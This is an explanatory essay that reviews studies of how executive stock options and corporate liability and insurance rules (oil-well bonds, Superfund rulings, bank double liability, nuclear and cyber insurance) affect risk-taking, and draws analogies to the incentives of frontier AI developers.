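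Other factors could also produce the correlation. Young companies often pay in options because they are short of cash, and their share prices swing because their prospects are uncertain. People who enjoy risk may look for jobs that pay in options, and would take risks under any contract. Both explanations could easily apply to an AI startup.

Part of the correlation may even be mechanical. Researchers usually calculate vega, an executive's gain from a more volatile share price, with the Black-Scholes formula, which uses share-price volatility as an input. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang warn in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* that vega and volatility can move together for this reason alone.

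### Grants that arrive on a timetable

Many boards set option grants for two or more years at a time. Under a fixed-value plan, an executive might receive options worth $1 million every year until the plan ends, when the board usually sets a higher figure. Grants therefore rise in steps, and different companies reach those steps in different years. In *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) used this timing to separate the effect of options from the reasons boards grant them.

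A board might start a new plan early because it expects the company to take more risk. To avoid this problem, Shue and Townsend used the length of each executive's previous plan to predict the year the current one would end. The value of new grants grew about 14% faster in those predicted years than in others.

Shue and Townsend's second test used fixed-number plans, which grant the same number of options every year. An option to buy at today's share price is worth more when that price is higher. A boom in the industry therefore raises the value of the next grant under a fixed-number plan, but not under a fixed-value plan. The researchers compared how companies' risk changed under the two kinds of plan when their industries did well or badly.

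Both tests used large listed US companies between 1992 and 2010, and they had similar results. When the value of new options rose by 10%, the volatility of the share price rose by 2.8% to 4.2%. For a company with a typical volatility of 29% a year, that is an increase to about 30%.

The paper's abstract attributes the increase largely to borrowing, but by the paper's own calculation borrowing accounts for 45% or 46% of it. Debt makes shares more volatile even if the business stays the same. Suppose a company is worth 100 and its value may rise or fall by 10. If it has no debt, its shares gain or lose 10%. If it owes 50, its shares are worth 50 and may rise to 60 or fall to 40, a change of 20%. The paper's estimates of the effect on investment, including research spending, were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

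Gormley and colleagues object that this method works only if boards choose their plans without considering their effect on risk. Shue and Townsend offer some evidence against this objection. Volatility did not rise significantly in years when grants were predicted to grow but didn't, and companies did not announce more new products in years of predicted growth than in other years. The plans also cover only about three in ten of the executive-years with option pay, although giving more weight to companies that resembled those without such plans produced similar results.

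The estimates describe the effect of increasing grants by around 10% to 15%. Much larger grants might make executives more cautious, as the theory allows. Volatility and borrowing at large public companies stayed roughly stable over the whole period, even though option pay grew enormously in the 1990s. Either other forces offset the effect of options, or the effect of small changes doesn't scale up.

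### When a chemical turns out to cause cancer

An AI company may discover that a model it has already released is more dangerous than it thought. Gormley and colleagues studied a close parallel in manufacturing and other industries. When the US National Toxicology Program adds a chemical to its list of carcinogens, companies whose workers have already handled the chemical face a sudden risk of lawsuits and new regulation, and they can't undo the past exposure.

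The study compared 143 affected companies with 341 unaffected ones in similar industries, before and after additions to the list between 1985 and 2004. Gormley and Matsa had earlier estimated a typical potential liability at about 5% of a company's assets. A loss of that size would make the median company 30 times as likely to fall into financial distress.

The study examined how hard executives tried to reduce a risk they had not chosen, rather than whether options lead them to take new gambles. It measured each executive's vega in the year before the chemical was added to the list, so the response to the news could not have affected vega. The variance of the share price (volatility squared) rose by about 0.10 at the average affected company, against a sample mean of 0.23, and by about 0.15 where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation above average.

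Executives with high vega did less to offset the danger to the company. They made smaller cuts to research spending and built up less cash. They were also 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to spread risk by buying an unrelated business. The evidence that they reduced debt less is weaker and loses statistical significance when the researchers control for other company characteristics.

Delta, which measures how much an executive's wealth depends on the share price itself, had the opposite effect, and executives with high delta cut debt more and saved more cash. This fits Ross's magnification effect, in which a larger stake makes a cautious person want the company's value to fluctuate less.

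Boards also responded to the news by changing new pay awards so that each extra percentage point of volatility added $7,600 less to the value of an executive's annual awards. This reverse causation makes simple correlations unreliable. Executives at affected companies also cashed in over $1 million more in options than those at other companies.

New awards changed total incentives slowly because executives kept many of their old options. Three years after the news, awards granted before it still accounted for almost half of the executives' vega. The decline in total vega became statistically significant only in the sixth year. An AI company's board would face the same delay if it discovered a dangerous capability and stopped granting options that day. Replacing the chief executive lowers vega faster, since new chief executives at affected companies started with much lower vega than their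 predecessors.

The study has two main weaknesses. It identified workers' exposure to the chemical by industry rather than by company, so some of the 143 companies may never have used it. Executives also did not receive their vega at random. A bold person might choose a job with many options and also respond calmly to bad news because of temperament. The results held after controlling for age, time in the job and the company's financial strength, but Gormley and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out this explanation.

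A larger limitation for the AI comparison is that the study measured effects on the companies' finances, not on their workers. Buying an unrelated business reduces the risk to an executive's wealth but does not make a factory safer. Share prices also tended to fall when affected companies announced such purchases. A lab chief with low vega might likewise respond to a dangerous model by buying a stable software business instead of fixing the model. Saving cash could at least help victims by leaving more money to pay their claims.

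### The rule that made options look expensive

Before 2005, most US companies recorded no expense when they granted options to buy shares at the current price. An accounting rule called FAS 123R then required them to record the estimated value of options as an expense. The rule made options look much less attractive in a company's accounts without changing how they reward risk.

Companies soon cut back on stock options. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) estimates that options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points. Companies replaced them with bonuses, long-term awards and restricted stock, so vega fell considerably while delta changed little.

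If convex pay causes risk-taking, these companies should have become more cautious. Hayes and colleagues found little evidence of this in their investment, borrowing or overall risk. They also found that companies with the most to gain from executives taking risks, such as those with large research budgets, generally cut options as readily as others. The companies facing the largest accounting charges cut the most. Many boards had apparently granted options because they seemed cheap, and gave little thought to their effect on risk.

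Carline and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 1,327 companies over the six years before the rule and the six years after 2005, and compared those whose option costs were above the median with the rest. To measure a company's risk, they treated it as a collection of businesses and assigned each business the share-price movements of firms that operated only in that industry, rather than using the company's own share price.

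By this measure, annual volatility fell by 8.3 percentage points more at the heavily affected companies than at the others, or about a fifth of its earlier level. These companies invested about as much as before, but they opened businesses in safer industries and closed riskier ones. The industries they moved into also had poorer growth prospects, so the added caution probably cost shareholders money.

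*The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* (Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues, 2013) examined hedging, which executives can change more easily. Oil and gas producers can hedge by fixing a price today for what they will sell later. Among the 42 producers in the sample, those that had paid their chief executives in options raised the hedged share of their production by 13.6 percentage points after the rule, relative to the ten that had not. The average before the rule was 22%.

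If the oil price falls by $10, a producer that has raised its hedged share from 22% to 35.6% loses $644 per 100 barrels instead of $780. A second comparison, with seven producers that already counted options as an expense, also showed a sharp increase in hedging. In the published version, Bakke and colleagues (2016) describe the evidence for a causal effect as strong, but with groups of only ten and seven companies, chance could easily have affected the result.

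### Why studies of the same rule disagree

The findings may differ partly because, as Bakke and colleagues point out, a company can change its hedges almost overnight, whereas new projects and debts take much longer to adjust. When they ran tests like those of Hayes and colleagues on their own sample, they found much the same as that earlier study. The difference therefore probably came more from the choice of outcome and comparison than from anything unusual about oil companies.

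The comparison is difficult because the rule applied to every listed company at about the same time, so a before-and-after study also picks up everything else that changed, including the approach of the financial crisis. Comparing companies that used options heavily with those that used them lightly helps, but only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The rule also wasn't a complete surprise. Gormley and colleagues note that over a hundred companies had voluntarily started counting options as an expense as early as 2002.

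The measure used by Carline and colleagues falls when a company moves into safer industries, but also when share prices in its existing industries become less volatile. Technology companies used options heavily, and their share prices were extremely volatile around 2000, so a return to normal volatility could be mistaken for executives taking less risk. Carline and colleagues found no significant difference in trends between the two groups before the rule, and the businesses that companies opened and closed suggest that executives did change strategy. Even so, some of the 8.3 points may have come from the end of the dot-com crash.

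Executives' pay may also have lost less convexity than the fall in option grants suggests. Shue and Townsend report that many companies switched to performance-vesting shares, which pay nothing until the company reaches a target. By 2008, nearly 40% of equity awards had such conditions. An executive who gave up options for these shares still had a convex payoff, and so might well have taken as much risk as before. Bakke and colleagues found very few such awards at the oil companies they studied, so the fall in convexity there was more likely to be real. An AI company that replaced options with awards for reaching a target market value would be making the same switch to performance-based awards.

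These explanations do not resolve every conflict. Bakke and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Chava and Purnanandam in which companies held more cash after the rule, as expected if executives became more cautious. In Carline and colleagues' sample, the heavily affected companies spent down their cash, apparently to pay for restructuring. The studies of the rule make it plausible that less convex pay leads to more caution, but they give no reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

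### Risk that executives can hedge

An executive might respond to options by taking some kinds of risk and not others. Systematic risk comes from movements in the whole market, while firm-specific risk comes from the company's own successes and failures. If a company becomes more exposed to the market, its chief executive can compensate by holding fewer shares in other companies. The chief executive has no similar way to offset the failure of the company's own product.

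In *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value*, Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012) found that vega raised systematic risk but had no detectable effect on firm-specific risk. In takeovers, executives with high vega likewise bought companies that added more systematic risk than other companies they could have bought, but no more firm-specific risk.

This matters because the risk in research is mostly specific to the firm. Whether a new training method fails has little to do with the stock market. The payoff from building more data centers depends more on whether demand for AI keeps growing, and an executive could partly offset that risk by selling shares in chipmakers. On this evidence, options would encourage executives to build data centers more than to pursue unusual research.

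This finding is less secure than those based on a sudden change in law or science. To separate cause from effect, Armstrong and Vashishtha had to assume that features such as a company's cash and past profits did not directly influence its mix of risks. Gormley and colleagues question that assumption. Carline and colleagues found that both kinds of risk fell after the accounting rule, which suggests that convex pay had been encouraging both.

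### When more options bring less risk

The theory predicts that people with a great deal of wealth in options may avoid risk to protect it. Earlier work had fitted a straight line to the relation between vega and research spending, and found that spending rose with vega. To test the prediction, Billings, Moon and colleagues fitted a curve instead in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* They found that spending rose with vega at low and moderate levels, then leveled off and declined at higher ones.

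The returns on research followed a similar curve, whether measured by later earnings or by patents. Billings and colleagues infer that executives with very high vega chose safer projects, which tend to earn less. The pattern was strongest among managers with the most wealth in their company's shares and options, as the theory predicts. Spending on buildings and equipment, which is usually less risky than research, showed no such curve.

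No outside event changed vega in this study, so the results could have other explanations. For example, companies that spend heavily on research may run out of their best ideas, which would lower the return without any change in executives' willingness to take risks. The curve in research spending also weakens when the researchers compare the same executive at the same company over time, though they had only about four years of data for each.

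The timetable study gives some independent support. Shue and Townsend found that new grants affected volatility three to five times as much when they were large relative to the options an executive already held. A new option package may therefore influence an outsider hired as chief executive of an AI company much more than it would a founder with years of accumulated equity.

All of this evidence concerns managers, although Billings and colleagues use the word "employee" in their title. It may not apply to engineers and researchers below that level. Vega rewards only those who can make the share price more volatile, and one engineer among thousands can rarely do that. That engineer might still be able to skip an important safety test, but any gain would more likely come from a promotion or meeting a deadline than from a slightly more valuable option.

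### Bank chiefs in the 2008 crisis

Many people blamed the financial crisis on bankers' pay. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this explanation on 95 large US banks. They measured each chief executive's pay and holdings at the end of 2006, then tracked the bank's share price from July 2007 to December 2008.

Banks whose chief executives had more vega did no worse than others. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses also did no worse, once the comparison accounted for differences such as size. But banks did worse when their chief executives stood to gain or lose more money from changes in the share price. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. The incentives of the four next-highest-paid executives showed no relation to the banks' results.

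The chief executives' shares were worth $61.5 million on average at the end of 2006, and by the end of 2008 they had lost an average of $31.5 million on them. The median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the executives reported no share sales, and a search for hedges found none. The proportion of their older options that were out of the money rose from 12% to about 70% over the same period.

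Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives probably took risks they mistakenly thought were good for shareholders. An executive who had seen the crash coming would have sold their shares. A large stake gives people a reason to avoid only the losses they think are possible. An AI founder with billions of dollars in plain shares could likewise misjudge the risk of a dangerous model.

The results are weaker evidence against an effect of convexity in general than against an effect of option grants. Black and Scholes observed that shares in an indebted company are themselves options. A typical bank in the sample had tangible equity of about 7% of its assets, so a 7% fall in the value of those assets would wipe out its shareholders. The vega measure left out shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that this may understate executives' incentive to take risks. Executives whose interests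 were aligned with shareholders' may have stood to gain, as shareholders did, from gambling with depositors' and taxpayers' money. The fact that executives held on to their shares is also consistent with this explanation, because such a gamble can be worthwhile on average and still end badly.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the competing view that pay encouraged excessive risks, which benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders. Billings and colleagues report that Bhagat and Bolton later attributed the crisis to excessive option pay. Estimates of executives' losses depend on the starting date. Fahlenbrach and Stulz count losses from the end of 2006 and leave out the bonuses and share sales of earlier years, which they acknowledge were large. An executive who had already collected large sums could lose most of the value of their remaining shares and still come out well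 ahead.

The government rescue program put money into 54 of the 98 banks in the original sample, so the crisis is the clearest case in these studies of losses spreading beyond a company and its investors. But the researchers measured returns on shares, equity and assets, not the cost to taxpayers or to people who lost their jobs. They found no evidence that the relation between executives' incentives and accounting returns differed at the rescued banks.

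### What the measures leave out

Researchers judged risk by share-price volatility, debt, research spending and similar measures because companies report them. Each of these measures can change without making outsiders safer.

| Change that would count as lower risk | Likely effect on outsiders |
|---|---|
| A lab drops an uncertain but harmless research project | None |
| A lab cuts its research budget by ending safety work | More danger |
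| An oil producer fixes its selling price in advance | None, because its wells are no safer |
| A lab sells a dangerous product line to another company | None, if the new owner runs it the same way |
| A lab saves more cash | Victims of an accident are more likely to receive compensation |

Share-price volatility excludes harm that a company doesn't pay for. In the earlier example, a release adds 3 to a lab's value but has a one-in-ten chance of doing 60 of damage to outsiders. If the lab pays for none of that damage, its share price stays stable whether or not the release hurts people, and a researcher measuring volatility would classify the release as safe.

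Rare disasters are also hard to detect in a short record, even when the company would bear the losses. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a company exposed to it has about a 90% chance of avoiding it for ten years. Its share price may show no sign of the danger in that time. The banks in the sample looked healthy in 2006, when none made a loss and all had more capital than regulators required.

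Debt may be the measure most closely connected to outside harm. In an earlier example, a lab with assets of 300 would spend 5 to remove a 2% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it, since 2% of 300 is 6. Suppose its executives receive more options and respond as those in the timetable study did, by borrowing. The lab borrows 200 and pays the money out to its shareholders. Its business is still worth 300, but the shareholders now have only 100 to lose. The precaution saves them 2 on average and still costs 5, so they would rather skip it. Unless the lenders insist on the precaution, outsiders now face a danger that the lab would previously have paid to remove.

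## What happened when other industries changed liability and insurance rules

The studies of executive pay judged risk by its effects on companies and their investors. Research on liability comes closer to measuring harm to outsiders, because US governments keep records of abandoned oil wells, toxic waste and leaking fuel tanks. Courts and legislatures have also changed who pays for such damage, sometimes for only one of two similar groups of companies, so researchers can compare their behavior.

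### Bonds for Texas oil producers

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator must plug it so that it doesn't leak methane or salty water. Plugging costs money and brings in no revenue. An operator with few other assets can pump a well until it runs dry, go out of business and leave an "orphan well" for the state to plug.

A 2001 Texas law made this harder by requiring every producer to post a bond. A producer could deposit assets with the state or buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the producer goes out of business and leaves environmental costs behind. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on a producer's finances and safety record.

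Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects by comparing producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one. He could do this for a year because each producer had to comply when its annual license came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the renewal month depended on when the producer had first applied for a license. A fifth of the producers took in less than about $27,000 a year, and four-fifths took in less than about $1.05 million.

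The table shows the percentage of producers that left the industry each year, counting from March to February.

| Producers by size | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Third fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Boomhower estimates that the requirement pushed out about 6% of producers at once, raising the exit rate almost 70% above its usual level. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their output by about 5% on average, while the largest 20% produced as much as before.

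The environmental record improved too. Before the requirement, departing producers left about 0.08 orphan wells per lease they had operated, and afterwards about 0.025. New orphan wells statewide fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

The evidence on exits is the strongest, because exits jumped in Texas just as the bonds became compulsory and did not jump in neighboring Louisiana. The figure for blowouts is less certain because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual producers and had to compare statewide totals before and after the law. The estimated fall in blowouts is 69%, or 51% when Louisiana is used as a comparison.

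A bond requirement can reduce accidents by making producers more careful or by replacing careless producers with careful ones. If insurers can't observe how careful a producer is, the premium works like a tax on being in the business, and the requirement can only reduce accidents by replacing producers. In Texas, the producers with the worst environmental records left, and larger companies with better records took over much of their output. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the rollout year, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. For their most productive leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. Most of the good wells therefore kept pumping under new operators. The lost production was expensive, and some of it may have done more harm than it was worth.

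The requirement may also have driven out some small producers that would have plugged their wells without a bond. An insurer has to investigate each producer and charge for that work, so the premium can exceed the damage it expects to pay for.

### Selling the liability to someone else

A bond also has little effect if it is too small. *Poisoned Wells*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, criticizes the bonds for drilling on federal land. A company could cover all its federal leases in a state with a single $25,000 bond, an amount set in the 1950s. Plugging one well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so the bond might cover one well at the low end of that range. Public Citizen calculated that existing bonds would cover between 1.1% and 6.5% of cleanup costs. Even in Texas, taxpayers still pay to plug wells that bankrupt companies leave behind, according to Marketplace's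 *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025).

A rich company can avoid the cost of plugging an old well by selling the well to a poorer company. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year. Wells with little revenue left were the most likely to change hands, and they tended to go to smaller companies. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Such wells were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged if they went from a large company to a small one than if a large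 company kept them.

Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, though it doesn't cover the wells that had stopped producing and were still unplugged. A small operator may have lower costs and so be able to keep a weak well going for longer, and wells that went to small companies were more likely to remain in production. The sales also weren't random, so sellers may have got rid of the wells that were hardest to plug.

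An AI lab that expects claims over an old model could sell it to a company with few assets, much as an oil major sells a nearly depleted well. Keeping the lab liable for models it trained, even after it sells them, would prevent it from avoiding claims this way.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

A company can also keep a dangerous business and put it in a subsidiary. Limited liability normally protects the parent because it is the subsidiary's shareholder. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a US Supreme Court ruling that strengthened this protection.

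Under the Superfund law of 1980, those responsible for a toxic site must pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million. American courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In some regions, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to, while in others it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998. Since then, ordinary oversight has not made a parent liable, and a parent is liable as an operator only if it runs the polluting facility itself.

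The ruling changed the law for about half of the plants in the study and left it much the same for the rest. Akey and Appel compared plants across these two groups that had the same parent company or used the same chemicals. For instance, a company with one plant in California and another in Texas gained protection for the California plant and already had it for the Texas plant. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003.

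Over the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Their output and employment did not change noticeably. The plants cut back by 15% to 17% on modifying equipment and production processes to reduce pollution, but continued cheaper measures such as better record-keeping as before. Investors seem to have understood the ruling's value, since shares of the most affected parent companies rose about 1% around the time the court heard the case.

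The increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial condition, as the judgment-proof model predicts, because a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. It also came mainly from companies whose executives had high vega. This is one of the few findings that link convex pay to harm suffered by outsiders, since the studies of share-price volatility could not detect such harm. It is weaker than the main result because companies with high-vega executives may differ from others in many ways, whereas the court changed liability without regard to executives' pay.

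Akey and Appel relied on plants' own reports of their emissions. Plants face penalties for false reports but not for high emissions, which makes deliberate underreporting less likely. The 5% to 9% increase is in pounds of waste, and the harm to people nearby could have risen by more or less than that. The regulator may also have changed its behavior, because it had less to gain from pursuing a nearly insolvent subsidiary once it could no longer pursue the parent.

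A ruling ten years later had the opposite effect. Companies had been able to shed some cleanup costs as debts in bankruptcy. In 2008, a federal court held that the successor to Apex Oil still had to clean up a site that Apex had contaminated before its bankruptcy, because a cleanup order under a federal waste law was not a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. Such cleanups would now use money that lenders might otherwise have recovered.

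Levine (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, reports that after the July 2008 ruling, heavy polluters released less of the chemicals the law covered, without cutting production. The fall was larger at companies closer to bankruptcy. Lenders also charged these companies higher interest. The worst of the financial crisis came shortly after the ruling, but it is unlikely to explain the fall, because a general slump should also have reduced releases of chemicals outside the law, and those did not change.

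The lenders' response matters because lenders can put pressure on a company before an accident happens. In the earlier example, the lab that borrowed 200 no longer had a financial reason to avoid a disaster. A lender that would be repaid only after the victims would have had reason to insist on the precaution. The Apex result suggests that lenders do act on such incentives, at least for pollution, which they can check against published records.

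### Bankers who stood to lose more

Changes in bankers' personal liability offer evidence about individuals rather than companies. Before nineteenth-century reforms, a married woman's property largely belonged to her husband, and his creditors could take it. New laws in New England protected the property of women who married afterwards from their husbands' creditors. A banker whose household owned $20,000, half of it from his wife, could lose all of it under the old law but only $10,000 under the new one.

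*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares New England banks between 1867 and 1880 by when their managers married. Managers who married after a new law took effect had less liability. Their banks borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, were slower to admit losses, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. These managers were probably younger, which could also have made them bolder. But the effects were strongest for those whose liability had fallen the most, and youth alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

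American regulators had already tried a broader version of personal exposure. Under double liability, the owner of a bank share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and then owe up to another $100 if the bank failed. Suppose a bank has safe assets of 100, deposits of 90, and shares with a total face value of 10. It could swap those assets for a gamble with equal odds of being worth 120 or 80.

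| Shareholders' position | Safe assets of 100 | Gamble succeeds (120) | Gamble fails (80) | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | 10 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Double liability | 10 | 30 | −10 | 10 |

The gamble gains shareholders 5 on average at the depositors' expense under limited liability, but nothing under double liability. Their payoff under double liability is still convex, but it goes flat only when assets fall below 80. If the gamble paid 140 or 60 instead, depositors would again bear part of the loss, and shareholders would average 20 from it, compared with 10 from the safe assets.

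Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size during the Great Depression, pairing six limited-liability states with neighboring double-liability states. Trouble, including closures, forced sales and emergency share issues, was 29% more common at the limited-liability banks. Adjusting for local conditions using national banks, which had double liability everywhere, did not overturn the result.

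The evidence on double liability is mixed. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) compared banks in New York, which had double liability for state banks, with banks in New Jersey, which did not. It found no sign that double liability made banks hold more cash or capital before the Depression. Aldunate and colleagues also found no such difference for 1928. Double liability may still have led banks to choose safer loans, which cash and capital levels would not show.

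Depositors' behavior complicates the comparison, because double liability gave them a second source of repayment and so less reason to watch the bank or withdraw at the first bad news. During the Depression, limited-liability banks in the New York and New Jersey sample lost an extra 2.75% of their deposits every six months compared with double-liability banks. Anderson and colleagues think depositors were disciplining banks that offered them less protection, while Aldunate and colleagues think those banks were in worse shape. If the first reading is right, some double-liability banks may have survived because depositors left their money in, rather than because managers had been careful.

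The disagreement matters less for harm to strangers. Someone whose bank account is emptied with an AI system's help has no deposit at the lab to withdraw, so making the lab's owners liable would not make victims monitor the lab any less. It might still make lenders monitor it less.

Congress began to dismantle double liability after 1933. Shareholders had received bills for failed banks during the Depression, though many had played no part in running them. The marriage laws, by contrast, changed the exposure of the managers who made the loans. Increasing the liability of people who can't influence a decision seems likely to cause resentment without making the decision much more careful.

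### Premiums for leaking fuel tanks

Liability insurance can also make a company pay now for harm it may cause later, but only if the premium depends on the risk. Underground tanks at American filling stations are a good test of this. Old steel tanks rust and leak fuel into groundwater. Federal law requires owners to show they could pay for a cleanup, and most states responded by setting up public funds that charged careful and careless owners about the same.

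Michigan closed its public fund for tank leaks to new claims in 1995, and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. The insurers charged more for old tanks and for tanks without good leak detection, so owners could save money by replacing them. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) followed individual sites over fourteen years and compared Michigan with states that kept public funds. They estimated that the switch reduced costly leaks by more than 20%, which over eight years prevented more than 3,000 leaks and avoided over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm.

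This is the clearest case of insurance reducing harm, but the risk was easy for insurers to assess. A tank's age and construction are simple to check, rust is predictable, and thousands of past leaks showed which tanks were dangerous. Owners had previously paid a flat price, so the comparison is between insurance priced by risk and insurance that was not. It does not show that owners with private cover were more careful than they would have been if they had faced the full cost themselves.

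### The shared bill for a nuclear accident

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in the size of the possible disaster. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover and companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. At first the government promised to pay claims above the private cover, up to a limit. Since an amendment in 1975, the industry has gradually taken over responsibility for those claims.

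The system now works in three steps:

- Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, which pays first.
- If claims exceed that, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident. They pay only after an accident, in installments of no more than about $25 million a year, so the charge is called a retrospective premium.
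- With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to pay for anything more.

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to outsiders. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same $47 million as everyone else, which is about 1% of the damage. Above the liability cap, another billion dollars of damage adds nothing to what the owner owes. The 2011 Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion, so damage could plausibly exceed the cap.

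These rules alone give an operator little reason to be careful, but they do give operators a reason to worry about each other's safety, because all of them have to pay for an accident at any plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. The grades also affect what plants pay for property insurance from a company the operators jointly own. The liability insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants and adjust premiums based on what they find.

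It is very hard to tell how much safety these arrangements have added. American plants became more reliable after 1979, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules. Every reactor was subject to both changes, so there is no comparison group like the plants outside the reach of the Bestfoods ruling. Operators also have a strong reason besides liability to avoid accidents. Three Mile Island cost the liability insurers about $70 million in claims and legal expenses, while cleaning up the wrecked reactor cost about $1 billion, and its owners lost a plant that had been running for only a few months.

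An AI lab might lose much less of its own property in a disaster than a nuclear operator would. A model that helped someone attack a power grid would still work the next day, and the lab could keep selling it unless a court, a regulator or its customers intervened. The same liability rules could therefore lead the lab to take less care than a nuclear operator does.

### Insurance against hacking

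Insurers have struggled more with cyber insurance, which covers companies' costs from hacking and data theft. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI, lists ways insurers fail to reduce harm. Some underprice policies to win market share, and some encourage policyholders to tick boxes or hide information instead of becoming safer.

Cyber insurance grew quickly and was profitable during the 2010s, so an insurer that asked too many questions could lose a customer to a rival that asked fewer. Many insurers sold policies based on a short questionnaire and never examined the customer's network. After a break-in, the insurer would often send a lawyer first, and lawyers tend to discourage written findings that a plaintiff could later obtain. This protects the policyholder in court but makes it harder for anyone else to learn what went wrong.

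Insurance claims for ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, surged around 2020. Insurers responded by raising prices steeply, reducing cover and beginning to refuse customers who did not require a second proof of identity at login. Insurers can therefore make companies more secure against such attacks, but they did so only after suffering losses. Insurers that waited for claims from an AI catastrophe would act too late to prevent it.

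Hacks are also harder to predict than rust. Intruders change methods when one is blocked, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's attacks. A single flaw can also hit thousands of companies on the same day. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, several of which refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the parties later settled. Lloyd's of London has since required its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standard cyber policies, which keeps the insurers solvent but leaves the worst losses to companies and the public.

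### How frontier AI compares

In the successful cases, whoever faced the loss could reduce the risk, as a parent company could by paying for cleaner equipment. Texas bond sellers and Michigan insurers could also tell careful customers from careless ones. The rules had less effect where owners could pass the liability on, as with old wells, or where the insurer charged everyone the same. AI seems to differ from the successful cases in several ways.

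| Setting | Who is exposed | Record of past losses | Can one event cause many losses? | Can harm exceed the company's assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil and gas | Thousands of producers | Long | Rarely | Often, for small producers |
| Fuel tanks | Thousands of owners | Long | Rarely | Often, for small owners |
| Nuclear power | Owners of about 95 reactors | Very few large accidents | Usually one site | Yes, in a severe accident |
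| Hacking | Most businesses | Long, but methods change | Yes | Sometimes |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | Short | Yes | Yes, in a catastrophe |

An insurer or regulator can examine five AI labs far more closely than Texas could examine thousands of drillers, and a frontier lab would struggle to operate unnoticed. But the exit of small firms, which did little damage in Texas, could do more in AI. When a driller left, a neighbor could take over its wells. If an insurance requirement drove out one of five labs, the rest would have one fewer competitor, and small developers might never enter. Whether outsiders would be safer depends on which labs left. In Texas, premiums reflected drillers' records, so those with the worst records left. A new lab has no record, and an insurer might charge it a high premium for that reason alone.

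With so few companies, insurers also have few claims to learn from. Suppose five labs each have the same annual chance of a disaster, either 1% or 2%. The chance that all five go ten years without one is 61% if the true figure is 1% and 36% if it is 2%. An insurer would learn little from a decade without disaster, even though the right premium is twice as high in the second case. Insurers would have to rely on tests and near misses, as the nuclear insurers' engineers do, but a lab's systems may change more in a year than a reactor does in a decade.

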